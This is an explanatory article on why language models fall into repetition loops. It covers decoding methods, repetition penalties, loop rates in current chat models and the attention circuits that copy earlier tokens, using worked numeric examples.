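# Why language models repeat themselves, and whether repetition shows that they lack knowledge

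## How a model picks its next word, and what counts as repetition

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The program writes one word or part of a word at a time, each based on all the text so far, including its own output. Sometimes it repeats itself. For example, it may name one drug three times in a list of medicines, or write the same sentence line after line until it reaches its length limit.

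A language model sometimes repeats itself because it lacks the knowledge to add anything new. But a model with plenty of relevant knowledge can repeat itself too, either because of the rule that picks its words or because earlier text makes the same words more likely to come up again. Telling when repetition shows a lack of knowledge therefore requires some understanding of how a model picks its next word.

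### From context to token

A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit of text that a model processes and produces. The context is all the text available to the model when it chooses the next token: the user's question, any standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, and whatever the model has written so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives the example context "So long and thanks for". A neural network uses that context to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In the book's toy vocabulary of four words, "all" gets a logit of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5.

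Logits can be any number, positive or negative, so they cannot serve as probabilities directly. The softmax function converts them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. At temperature 1, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "that" has a probability of 0.08.

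Here is a constructed example with drugs. A model is partway through a list of treatments, and only three names are in the running.

| Candidate | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.5 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Drug B | 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Drug C | 1 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

(Some columns add up to 1.01 because of rounding.) The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits. At temperature 1, a gap of 1 makes drug A about 2.7 times as likely as drug B. Temperature 0.5 doubles the gap, which squares the ratio to about 7.4. High temperatures shrink the gaps and make the probabilities more equal.

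Something still has to pick a token from these probabilities, and that step is decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here drug A. Temperature makes no difference to it, since dividing every logit by the same positive number leaves their order alone. Greedy decoding is also deterministic: the same model with the same context writes the same text every time. Jurafsky and Martin describe that text as "generic and often quite repetitive", and say that in practice people do not use greedy decoding with large models. (Researchers still use it a lot, because it makes experiments easy to repeat.)

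The usual alternative is sampling, a random draw weighted by the probabilities. At temperature 1, drug A would come up about two times in three, and drug C about one time in eleven. Plain sampling can produce strange sentences, because a real vocabulary has a long tail of odd tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up fairly often. Most systems therefore lower the temperature, cut off the tail, or both. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens up to a combined probability of about p.

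The model then adds the chosen token to the context and runs the whole calculation again. Once it has written "drug A", that name is part of the input for the next line, where the network's copying circuits can raise the name's logit. Each further repetition tends to make another one more likely, an effect called self-reinforcement.

### What counts as repetition

People use the word "repetition" for at least four different things, and some of them are much better evidence than others that a model lacks knowledge.

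Good prose needs a fair amount of repetition. A medical leaflet should call a drug by the same name throughout, and a song has a refrain. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about technical terms and concludes that a raw count of repeated words is inconclusive unless one also considers their function in the text. The best evidence comes from attempts to prevent repetition. A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applied a strong penalty to a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family while it wrote code in the Rust programming language. The penalty kept lowering the score of the correct command, `writeln!`, and the model drifted to `writable!`, which does not exist. Of 30 attempts, 22 ran to the length limit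 with worsening syntax. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter rule that forbids any repeated phrase. It lowered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by more than ten points on standard tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The paper's own method lowers a token's score only when the token would extend a word-for-word copy of an earlier passage, and it left those test scores roughly unchanged.

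Repeating an item in a list is different, because each entry is supposed to be new. A second "drug A" in a list of treatments is a mistake, however well it reads. In the extreme case, the model keeps repeating one entry. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked the smallest Gemma 4 model for the 88 official constellations, the first 47 entries of one answer were mostly right, and entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans".

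A model can also repeat itself by restating the same content in different words. A program that looks for identical strings won't catch this. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) sets out criteria for human graders. An answer fails if it repeats the same conclusion in the analysis, verification, summary and final answer without adding anything new, or if its reasoning keeps rejecting and recomputing one result. A single closing restatement is fine, and so is limited repetition for emphasis. In long outputs from the larger Gemma 4 models, Lazaridis and colleagues found what they call doom looping, in which the model spends thousands of tokens revisiting one uncertain fact, such as the title of a television episode, in slightly different words each time.

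The last kind is the verbatim loop, and it has an exact definition. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a cycle of length $n$ as a sequence of tokens $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ for which there is some starting point $T$ with

$$w_{t+n} = w_t \quad \text{for all } t \geq T.$$

In other words, from some point on, every token equals the one $n$ places earlier. The tokens before $T$ can be anything. If each word is one token, "the cat sat on the cat sat on the cat sat on…" is a loop of length 4. It also satisfies the definition for $n = 8$ and $n = 12$, but the smallest $n$ is the useful one.

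Real outputs end, so researchers must also decide how many repetitions count as a loop. Mahaut and Franzon selected cycles of more than one token that repeat at least twice. Lazaridis and colleagues required a stretch of 5 to 40 tokens to appear at least three times in a row at the end of the output. These differences make loop rates from different papers hard to compare directly. A definition based on exact repetition also misses the Volans list, because the entry number changes on every line. To catch such lists, Lazaridis and colleagues had to add a separate check that strips the numbering and looks for four identical lines in a row.

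### Knowledge, uncertainty and entropy

Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for saying that its weights store it. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's logits, and whatever they store is called parametric knowledge. The context is a separate source of information. A model whose weights hold nothing about a new drug can still answer questions about it if the user pastes in the leaflet, without any change to its weights. Context can also override stored knowledge. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which models changed their predictions to fit new information in the prompt that contradicted what they had learned in training. A model's own output is part of its context, so its mistakes can presumably override stored knowledge too.

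Ahdritz and colleagues use sentences about a Swedish lake to illustrate two kinds of uncertainty, epistemic and aleatoric. "Vänern is the largest lake in ___" has essentially one right continuation. If a model spreads its probability over several countries, its uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge and more learning could remove it. "Vänern is ___" can continue in many good ways, so even a perfectly informed model would spread its probability. This uncertainty is aleatoric. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), extra training data or relevant examples in the context can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but nothing reduces aleatoric uncertainty. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) counts a gap in knowledge as epistemic whether the training data lacked the fact or the network failed to learn it.

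The usual measure of how spread out the probabilities are is Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

For the three drugs at temperature 1, the terms are about 0.39, 0.50 and 0.31, which add up to an entropy of 1.2 bits. The entropy would be 0 if one drug were certain and 1.58 if all three were equally likely. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts it by almost half, to about 0.64 bits. The weights and logits are unchanged, and so is the model's knowledge of drugs, so an entropy figure means very little without the temperature used to calculate it.

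Entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is, but not why. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) states that this entropy does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A model can therefore have high entropy even when it knows the subject well. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's LLaMA-2 for the name of a president, and the top candidate, "Barack", got a probability of only 0.377. The model had many correct names to choose from.

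Entropy can also be low when the model has no knowledge, which is the case that matters for repetition. In the constructed example, suppose the model is in a low-knowledge state, meaning that its weights hold little or nothing about what should come next. All three drugs have a logit of 1, so each has a probability of one third. If drug A already appears two lines up and copying adds 4 to its logit, its probability rises to 0.96 and the entropy falls from 1.58 bits to about 0.26. The model now looks very sure, though it has learned nothing about any of the drugs.

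Ma and colleagues report a case that may be of this type. In a medical answer, a LLaMA-2 chat model repeated the name "Glucomannan", a dietary fibre it had already suggested. The name had a high probability although the logits as a whole were low, and they take this to mean that the model lacked knowledge but could still tell which word should come next. This interpretation depends on the absolute size of the logits, which softmax discards. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do 30 and 28. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) uses this general fact as the starting point for its proofs. Low logits can therefore count as evidence of ignorance only if there is some further reason to think their absolute level means something, and Ma and colleagues argue that training provides one.

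Even without that argument, there is good evidence that confidence is a poor guide to truth. *HACK* (2025) examined hallucinations (plausible statements that are false or unsupported) on questions whose answers the models had stored. Between 9% and 43% of these hallucinations came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. Because the models had the answers stored, this shows that a model can be certain and wrong, but not that it can be certain without knowledge. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) addresses that second case, noting that a model can produce low-entropy nonsense about things that do not exist, and that a well-trained "I don't know" has low entropy too. Asking the same question many times does not solve the problem, because, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) notes, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will pass a test of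 consistency.

### Ignorance or decoding artefact

Since neither the repeated word nor its probability settles the matter, the evidence has to come from changing something and seeing what happens.

A decoding artefact is a behaviour that would disappear under a different decoding rule with the model unchanged. It is fairly easy to test for by running the same model on the same context with sampling instead of greedy decoding. If the list now continues with real and suitable drugs, the model had the knowledge and the decoding rule caused the repetition. If it continues with an invented drug, the new rule has only replaced one symptom of ignorance with another. Counting loops can't distinguish these outcomes, because the repetition disappears in both, so it helps to read the text that replaces it.

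The Gemma 4 models' loops appeared under sampling at temperature 0.7, so greedy decoding cannot have caused them. When Lazaridis and colleagues edited the models' weights to suppress the loops, the failures in long outputs from the two larger models mostly shifted to endless self-correction. They write that "suppressing repetition cannot supply a missing fact".

Evidence that a model lacks knowledge should come from something other than the repetition itself. One test is to ask for the missing item alone, several times, each in a fresh context. If the model never gives the right answer, it probably doesn't know it. Another test is to compare a list of obscure items with an equally long list of familiar ones in the same format. If the model repeats itself only on the obscure list, length and format are not the cause. A better test is to supply the missing facts and see whether the repetition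 stops. If the facts go into the prompt, the context also changes, so the comparison needs a control prompt with irrelevant text of the same length.

Copying can also override knowledge that a model has, in which case copying, rather than ignorance or decoding, is the root cause of the repetition. To test for this, one can delete the earlier mention or replace it with another name. If the probability of the repeated token then falls steeply, the earlier mention was keeping it high.

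Repetition often comes from both the model's probabilities and the decoding method. If the three drugs again start with equal logits, but copying adds only 0.1 to drug A's logit instead of 4, drug A's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.36. Sampling would pick drug A only slightly more often, while greedy decoding would pick it on every line.

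## GPT-2 and the loops of greedy decoding

When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it showcased a fluent fake news story about English-speaking unicorns. GPT-2's best samples came from top-k sampling, which picks words partly at random. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) examined what happens when a program instead searches for the most probable continuation. The search did much worse than random sampling, even though a good model should give high probability to good text. Given the unicorn prompt, it produced a plausible opening about a scientific study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. This paper is the main source of the view that loops are a decoding artefact.

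### Five thousand passages

Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a version with 762 million weights, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They took web documents outside the training data, gave the model up to 40 tokens from the start of each, and generated up to 200 more. They produced 5,000 passages with each decoding method. They counted a passage as repetitive if a phrase of two or more tokens appeared at least three times at its end.

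One of the methods was beam search. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, because a slightly less probable word now may allow much more probable words later. Beam search reduces that risk by keeping several candidate texts at once (16 in the main comparison). At each step it extends each candidate with every possible next token and keeps the 16 most probable results.

| Decoding method | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
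|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| (Human text) | 0.28% | 12.38 |

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 12 means that the model's predictions were, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens at every step.

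Beam search looks better than greedy decoding partly because it produces shorter texts. The text ends sooner as the search widens, and with 64 or more candidates GPT-2 tended to stop right after the prompt.

Nucleus sampling is the original name of top-p sampling, and this paper introduced it. The nucleus $V^{(p)}$ is the smallest set of tokens for which

$$\sum_{x \in V^{(p)}} P(x \mid \text{context}) \geq p.$$

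The sampler rescales the probabilities inside the nucleus to add up to 1 and draws from them. In the three-drug example at temperature 1, with p = 0.9, the nucleus consists of drugs A and B, whose probabilities add up to 0.91. Drug C is excluded, and rescaling gives A 0.73 and B 0.27. (Without such a cut-off, GPT-2 wrote about a "umidauda", apparently a species of bird.) The size of the nucleus changes from step to step. If copying raises drug A's probability to 0.96, the nucleus contains only drug A, and the sampler always picks it, as greedy decoding would.

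The perplexity column offers a clue to why the most probable text is so repetitive. Human text scores 12.38 and greedy text 1.50, so people evidently don't write the most predictable thing. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a property of human language itself, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people avoid stating the obvious. They therefore doubted that larger models with the same training would solve the problem.

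In another of their examples, the prompt was a news sentence about young whales stranded on the coast of Western Australia. With beam search, GPT-2 repeatedly wrote that strandings had risen by more than 50 per cent in a year. With nucleus sampling, it didn't loop, but it described calves caught in the nets of whaling stations and then moved on to shrinking petrels, which are birds. The real article cited veterinary researchers who blamed poor nutrition. GPT-2 presumably lacked this information whichever decoding method was used, but it looped only with beam search, so missing knowledge alone cannot explain the loop.

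### Self-reinforcement

Holtzman and colleagues also repeated a phrase such as "I don't know" many times and recorded the probability that GPT-2 gave to each new copy. The probability rose with every repetition. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, whatever their length, and even for phrases put together at random.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this observation systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. Their model had 750 million weights, about the size of GPT-2 Large, and they trained it on Wikitext-103, a collection of more than 100 million words from Wikipedia. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and 1,000 from books, and made 1,000 more from random tokens. They repeated each sentence 100 times, fed the result to the model, and recorded the probability it assigned to every token in every copy. The researchers supplied all the text, so no decoding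 rule could affect these probabilities.

For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". In all three collections, one earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. With more copies, the probability rose almost without interruption until it levelled off. They also measured the share of tokens whose probability had risen and which were now the model's top choice, the one greedy decoding would pick. That share rose in the same way.

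Sentences that had a high probability to begin with gained the most when repeated. The probability of real sentences rose faster than that of random strings and levelled off higher. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it produces the kind of sentence that is easiest to get stuck on. Xu and colleagues suggest that sampling helps because it writes less probable sentences, which are less prone to repetition, and because a random draw can interrupt a copy that is under way.

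One of the random strings began "fría backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine", and the probability of "rounds" rose with each copy, like that of any other word. Such a string states no fact that a model could know or not know, so the rise comes from the repeated text alone. A very high probability in the middle of a loop therefore isn't evidence of knowledge.

### Explanations that blame the training

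Greedy decoding only picks the most probable token, so it doesn't explain why a repeated word becomes the most probable one. Two papers look for the reason in how the model was trained.

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the training objective. Standard training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token $x_t$ of a human text as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log p(x_t)$. They see two flaws in this objective. It puts little emphasis on which token ranks highest, although greedy decoding always picks that token. It also covers only the next token of human texts, not the long texts that the model writes itself, in which small errors can accumulate.

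Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of earlier tokens in the text, excluding the actual next token, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term. The loss grows when the model gives high probability to a token in $C_t$. In a further stage, the model writes its own continuations, and training lowers the probability of tokens that are part of a repeated phrase.

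All the models used greedy decoding. In the standard model's continuations, 44.2% of four-word sequences were duplicates. After both stages of unlikelihood training, the figure was 5.8%, compared with 0.6% for human text. The second stage was fine-tuning and took only 1,500 steps. The same kind of fine-tuning reduced GPT-2's figure from 50.6% to 4.2%.

One of their examples is a list of languages. The text said that a song had excerpts in different languages, and the standard model continued it with French, Spanish and Italian, then repeated "Portuguese" for the rest of the passage. GPT-2 did almost the same. The retrained model added German and went on to describe the verses. GPT-2's training data certainly included the names of more than five languages, so it had not run out of names to list. But it probably had no information about which languages were in this song, so the example can't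 show whether the repetition came from missing knowledge or from decoding. The same problem arises with a list of drugs for a rare disease.

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, blame the training text instead. They took five collections of text, including Wikipedia articles, legal documents and medical papers, and sorted the passages in each by how many repeated word pairs they contained. They then divided each sorted collection into six equal parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive greedy output, and this output contained more than ten times as much repetition as the training data.

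Sorting is a weak test on its own, since repetitive passages may differ from others in subject or style, so Li and colleagues also changed the training. While training on Wikipedia text, they hid a random 60% of repeated phrases from attention, the part of the network that looks back at earlier tokens, so that the model had fewer chances to learn from repetition. The share of duplicate word pairs in the output fell from 47% to just under 10%. Hiding the same number of random tokens lowered it only to 38%.

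This made the model worse at predicting real text. Its perplexity rose from 22.0 to 28.3, so it had been getting something useful out of repetition. Hiding the earlier mention of a phrase from an ordinary GPT-2 model barely changed the probability of grammatical words, such as articles and conjunctions, in the later mention, but noticeably lowered the probability of words tied to the subject of the text. A model thus learns to repeat a text's subject words, such as the name of the drug in a medical leaflet, because human writers repeat them.

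They go further and argue that repetition in the data is the fundamental cause, and that other remedies, including unlikelihood training, work because they penalise it. Their evidence for this is weaker. An earlier method, which discourages all the words already in the context, lowers duplicate word pairs from 47% to 12%. When they applied it only to words that repeat, the figure was 18%, and when they applied it to an equal number of context words chosen at random, it was 23%. Most of the improvement therefore came without targeting repeated words.

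### Is the loop a decoding artefact?

There is a very strong case that these loops are a decoding artefact, as defined in the previous section. With the same weights and prompts, greedy decoding looped in 74% of passages and nucleus sampling in 0.36%.

Plain sampling draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities, so the share of sampled passages that loop estimates the total probability the model assigns to looping passages. That share was 0.22%, slightly below the 0.28% found in human text, so by this measure GPT-2's probabilities were not skewed towards loops.

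A model can give loops very little probability and still loop three times out of four under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If a weighted coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 throws is all heads, though it is so unlikely that nobody would ever see it. Greedy decoding would produce that sequence because it picks the more probable side on every throw.

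Welleck and colleagues reply that a new decoding rule does not fix the core problem, because the model's probabilities "are clearly not correct". As evidence, they report that when their model predicted the next word in human text, its top guess was one of the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word was one of them only 49% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because top guesses will overuse common and recent words even if the probabilities behind them are exactly right. Similarly, someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time would guess heads on every throw.

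The retraining experiments are a better reply because they kept greedy decoding, changed the weights, and removed most of the repetition. So greedy decoding produces loops at the rate seen in GPT-2 only when the model's top choices lead back to earlier text. But removing repetition doesn't prove that the old probabilities were wrong, since making the probabilities worse can also remove it. Unlikelihood training raised perplexity from 25.6 to 26.7, and hiding repeated phrases raised it much more.

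DITTO, a method from Xu and colleagues, trains the model on artificial texts that repeat one sentence over and over, and teaches it to give each copy a lower probability than the last. Under greedy decoding, duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%. Perplexity on real text also fell, from 25.7 to 24.3, which means the model predicted human writing better after it was trained to repeat less. This suggests that something was wrong with the original probabilities. However, 22% of the four-word sequences in its greedy output were still duplicates, compared with 1.1% in human text.

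Sampling does not always end a loop, and Chen and Wang (2026) work out when it fails in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*. Suppose a model is repeating a ten-token sentence and gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.99. With plain sampling, the chance of one more copy is $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90, and the chance of ten more is about 0.37, so the loop will probably end soon. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, each of those tokens is the only one in the nucleus, so the chance of another copy is exactly 1. The loop cannot end while the probabilities stay that high, and Chen and Wang call such a position locked.

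To see how often this happens, they fed small chat models up to 200 copies of a sentence or a line of structured text. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, between 71% and 100% of these passages stayed locked through the last ten copies. With plain sampling, none did. A low temperature makes locking easier. If the program applies a temperature of 0.7 before it cuts off the tail, a token needs a probability of only 0.823 to lock. Nucleus sampling kept GPT-2 from entering loops, but it cannot break a loop once the repeated tokens are probable enough to lock.

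Greedy decoding, together with a learned tendency to reuse earlier text, therefore best explains GPT-2's loops. These papers show that loops can appear and disappear without any change in what the model knows. But none of them tested whether the model knew more about the subject than it wrote, so they can't rule out that missing knowledge made some of the loops more likely.

### Repetition penalties

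Sampling avoids most loops, but it can spoil a correct answer. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, a paper about a language model from the software company Salesforce, use the capital of Australia as their example. The model gives Canberra the highest probability and leaves a little for Melbourne, Sydney and other cities. Greedy decoding answers correctly every time, while sampling sometimes names the wrong city. To keep greedy decoding and avoid its loops, they proposed a penalty on tokens that the model has already written:

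$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/(\tau\,\theta_i)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(\tau\,\theta_j)}}$$

This is the softmax function with one addition, $\theta_i$, which equals $\theta$ if token $i$ is already in the output and 1 if it isn't. With $\theta$ = 1 nothing changes, and with $\theta$ = 1.2, the value they recommend, the logit of every used token is divided by 1.2. They note that the method works only if the model's probabilities are reliable enough.

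The penalty applies whether or not a repetition is necessary. Suppose a model is writing a letter about a patient and has to name the patient's drug a second time. The right name has a logit of 6.0, and a similar name that has not yet appeared has a logit of 5.0. For simplicity, assume that each name is one token and that the model chooses only between these two.

| Penalty | Logit of the right name | Logit of the wrong name | Probability of the right name |
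|---|---|---|---|
| None (1.0) | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.73 |
| 1.1 | 5.45 | 5.0 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 | 4.62 | 5.0 | 0.40 |

At a penalty of 1.3, the wrong drug is more likely than the right one, by about 60% to 40%, so greedy decoding would pick it every time. Without the penalty, the model gives the right name the higher probability. A reader who saw only the letter might think the model didn't know the right drug, but the decoding rule alone caused the error.

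Real models show the same effect. At a penalty of 1.30, Lazaridis and colleagues saw the invented `writable!` command in Gemma 4's Rust code and "I cannot help with that" turn into "I cannot help with thus". At 1.15 the code was unaffected.

The penalty's effect also depends on the absolute size of the logits, because the formula divides them, whereas softmax uses only the differences between them. If the two drugs have logits of 16 and 15 instead of 6 and 5, the right name still has a probability of 0.73 without a penalty, but a penalty of 1.3 lowers its logit to 12.3 and its probability to about 0.06. With logits of 1 and 0, the same penalty lowers the probability only to 0.68. Dividing a negative logit makes the repeated token more likely, since −6 divided by 1.3 is −4.6, so programs now usually multiply negative logits instead. As Chen and Wang point out, the strength of the penalty still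 depends on where a model's logits lie relative to zero, which has no effect on the probabilities before the penalty is applied.

Two other common penalties subtract from a token's logit instead of dividing it. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount if the token has already appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time it appears. Both had little effect when Weidmann and colleagues tested them on three small models. Their own method, DRY, acts only on word-for-word copies of earlier passages. It cut verbatim loops by 47% across 16,566 generated texts.

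A frequency penalty can badly damage very long outputs. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, tested it on two open models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Ordinary words came up so often that the penalty effectively banned them. The models then repeated some other token until the penalty ruled that one out too, and moved on to the next.

The penalty that Ginart and colleagues propose, the LZ penalty, borrows from file compression. The LZ77 algorithm, from 1977, shrinks a file by replacing any string that has occurred recently with a short pointer to the earlier copy. Text that the algorithm can compress well is repetitive text. At each step the LZ penalty therefore works out how many bits each possible next token would add to the compressed text, multiplies that number by a strength $\alpha$, and adds the result to the token's logit.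 There are three cases:

- A token that does not occur in the last 512 tokens is expensive to encode. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens it gets about +17.
- A token that occurs $\delta$ places back, without continuing a longer match, gets $\log_2 \delta$. That is +2 at a distance of 4 and +8 at a distance of 256.
- A token that would extend a copied passage costs almost nothing to encode and can get as little as −1.

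With the recommended $\alpha$ of 0.15, a token that continues a long copy ends up as much as 2.7 logits behind a fresh one.

In tests on hard science questions and competition mathematics, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens, the LZ penalty reduced loops to effectively zero, even at temperature 0, without changing accuracy. With the CTRL penalty, up to about 4% of answers still looped at low temperatures. Calculating the LZ penalty slowed generation by 0.03% on a 32-billion-parameter model.

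The two-drug example shows that the LZ penalty can also penalize a necessary repetition. If the right name last appeared 100 places back, the formula adds about 1.0 to its logit and 2.55 to the unused name's. The logits become 7.0 and 7.55, so the wrong drug is again more likely, at about 63%. A correct word's logit usually leads by much more than one, which is presumably why the penalty did little harm to the test scores. Ginart and colleagues expect trouble when a user asks for repetition, such as the letter "a" a hundred times.

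A penalty with an upper limit can also be too weak. Chen and Wang prove that it raises the probability at which a loop locks but can't rule out locking. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, a penalty of at most 3 logits raises the threshold from 0.9 to 0.9945, which a well-established loop can exceed. DRY has a hidden limit of this kind because, to protect formatting, it stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. In text full of these marks, the copied stretches look short and the penalty stays small. Chen and Wang found 199 loops that survived DRY in free generation, and all had at most seven tokens between marks. They therefore add a term that grows with the number of times a passage has recurred. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, this reduced the number of loops from 167 under DRY to 34, none of which reached the length limit.

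### How common loops are in chat models now

Ordinary chat models of 2025 and 2026 seldom loop when they write prose. According to Ginart and colleagues, the leading models largely no longer need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) also found little looping in several chat models, but reported that severe loops returned with models trained to reason at length.

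Part of the improvement comes from size. Li and colleagues found that repetition in greedy output from OPT, a family of models not tuned for chat, fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and only slowly after that. The 66-billion-parameter version was still highly repetitive. The text used for fine-tuning seems to matter more. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, the share of duplicate word pairs in its output fell from 48% to 15%. With instructions they built from Wikipedia text, which is more repetitive, the share was 54%, so learning to follow instructions was evidently not enough by itself to reduce repetition.

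How often a model loops depends heavily on the type of output. Chen and Wang ran small chat models at default settings. On prompts that asked for prose, Qwen3-4B never looped and Llama 3.1 8B looped in 7% of texts. On prompts for structured output, such as data records, they looped in 21% and 16% of texts, and three other models ranged from 1% to 34%. These models can run on a home computer, so the rates may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

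Few figures have been published for those systems. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) tested models on LoopBench, a set of problems designed to provoke loops. DeepSeek-Chat, a commercial model, looped in 8.3% of its LoopBench answers, almost always by cycling through digits, and in none of its answers on the other benchmarks. Ordinary chat models almost never looped through whole statements.

Loops are more frequent when a chat model's prompt gives it little direction. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found long repeated phrases and similar breakdowns in 6.8% of all outputs. The rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models. The paper links such text to prompts that lack the usual chat format, so ordinary users probably see much less of it.

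Developers still train models to avoid loops. *Jais 3*, a November 2026 report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a short training stage for this purpose alone. The developers collect texts in which the model has looped and find the token where each loop begins. They then train the model to favour other tokens at that point, chosen from those it had already ranked as plausible.

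## How attention copies a name that was already mentioned

A language model repeats a name by carrying it from earlier in the text to the point where the model is writing. In a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, attention heads do this. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024. Researchers have worked out in some detail what a few of them do.

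### What an attention head does

The network holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every token in the context. Each layer adds its results to these vectors. After the last layer, the vector at the final token determines the logits for the next token.

As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an attention head moves information from one token's vector to another's. It gives a weight to every token so far, and the weights add up to 1. It then takes something from each token's vector, in proportion to the weight, and adds the total to the vector at the current position:

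$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at token $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix fixed by training. The weight depends on how well $x_i$ matches $x_j$. The matrix determines what the head does with a token that has a high weight. In a copying head, it raises that token's logit.

### Induction heads

After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model will give "sat" a high probability. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit responsible, which consists of two attention heads in different layers.

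1. The first head adds information about the preceding token to each token's vector. The vector at "sat" now records that "cat" came just before.
2. The second head, called the induction head, acts in a later layer. At the second "cat", it gives the most weight to the token whose vector records a preceding "cat", which is "sat".
3. It then raises the logit of "sat".

If token A came before token B earlier in the text, the circuit makes B more likely the next time A appears. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, so the circuit works for any two tokens, whatever they mean. This would explain why even random strings became more probable with each copy in Xu and colleagues' experiments. The circuit should work just as well on the name of a drug that never appeared in the model's training data.

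### A drug name in three pieces

Most names take more than one token. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) found that 87% of the names in a standard test collection took at least two, and the median was three.

Suppose a model has listed five drugs, including imatinib, and is about to write the sixth. Assume that "imatinib" is three tokens, "im", "atin" and "ib", and that an induction head adds 5 to a token's logit when it gives that token its full weight. Assume also that the model has no knowledge favouring any candidate, so all the logits start equal.

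| Piece | Candidates | Added by copying | Probability without copying | Probability with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "im" | 10, of which 5 begin drugs already listed | 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| "atin" | 3 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| "ib" | 3 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

The first piece, "im", gets only a small boost because it follows a bullet point. All five earlier drugs also followed bullet points, so the head divides its weight among their first pieces and adds 1 to each. The piece "im" appears only once earlier in the text, so the head adds the full 5 to "atin", and then to "ib". Once the model has written "im", it has about a 97% chance of completing "imatinib".

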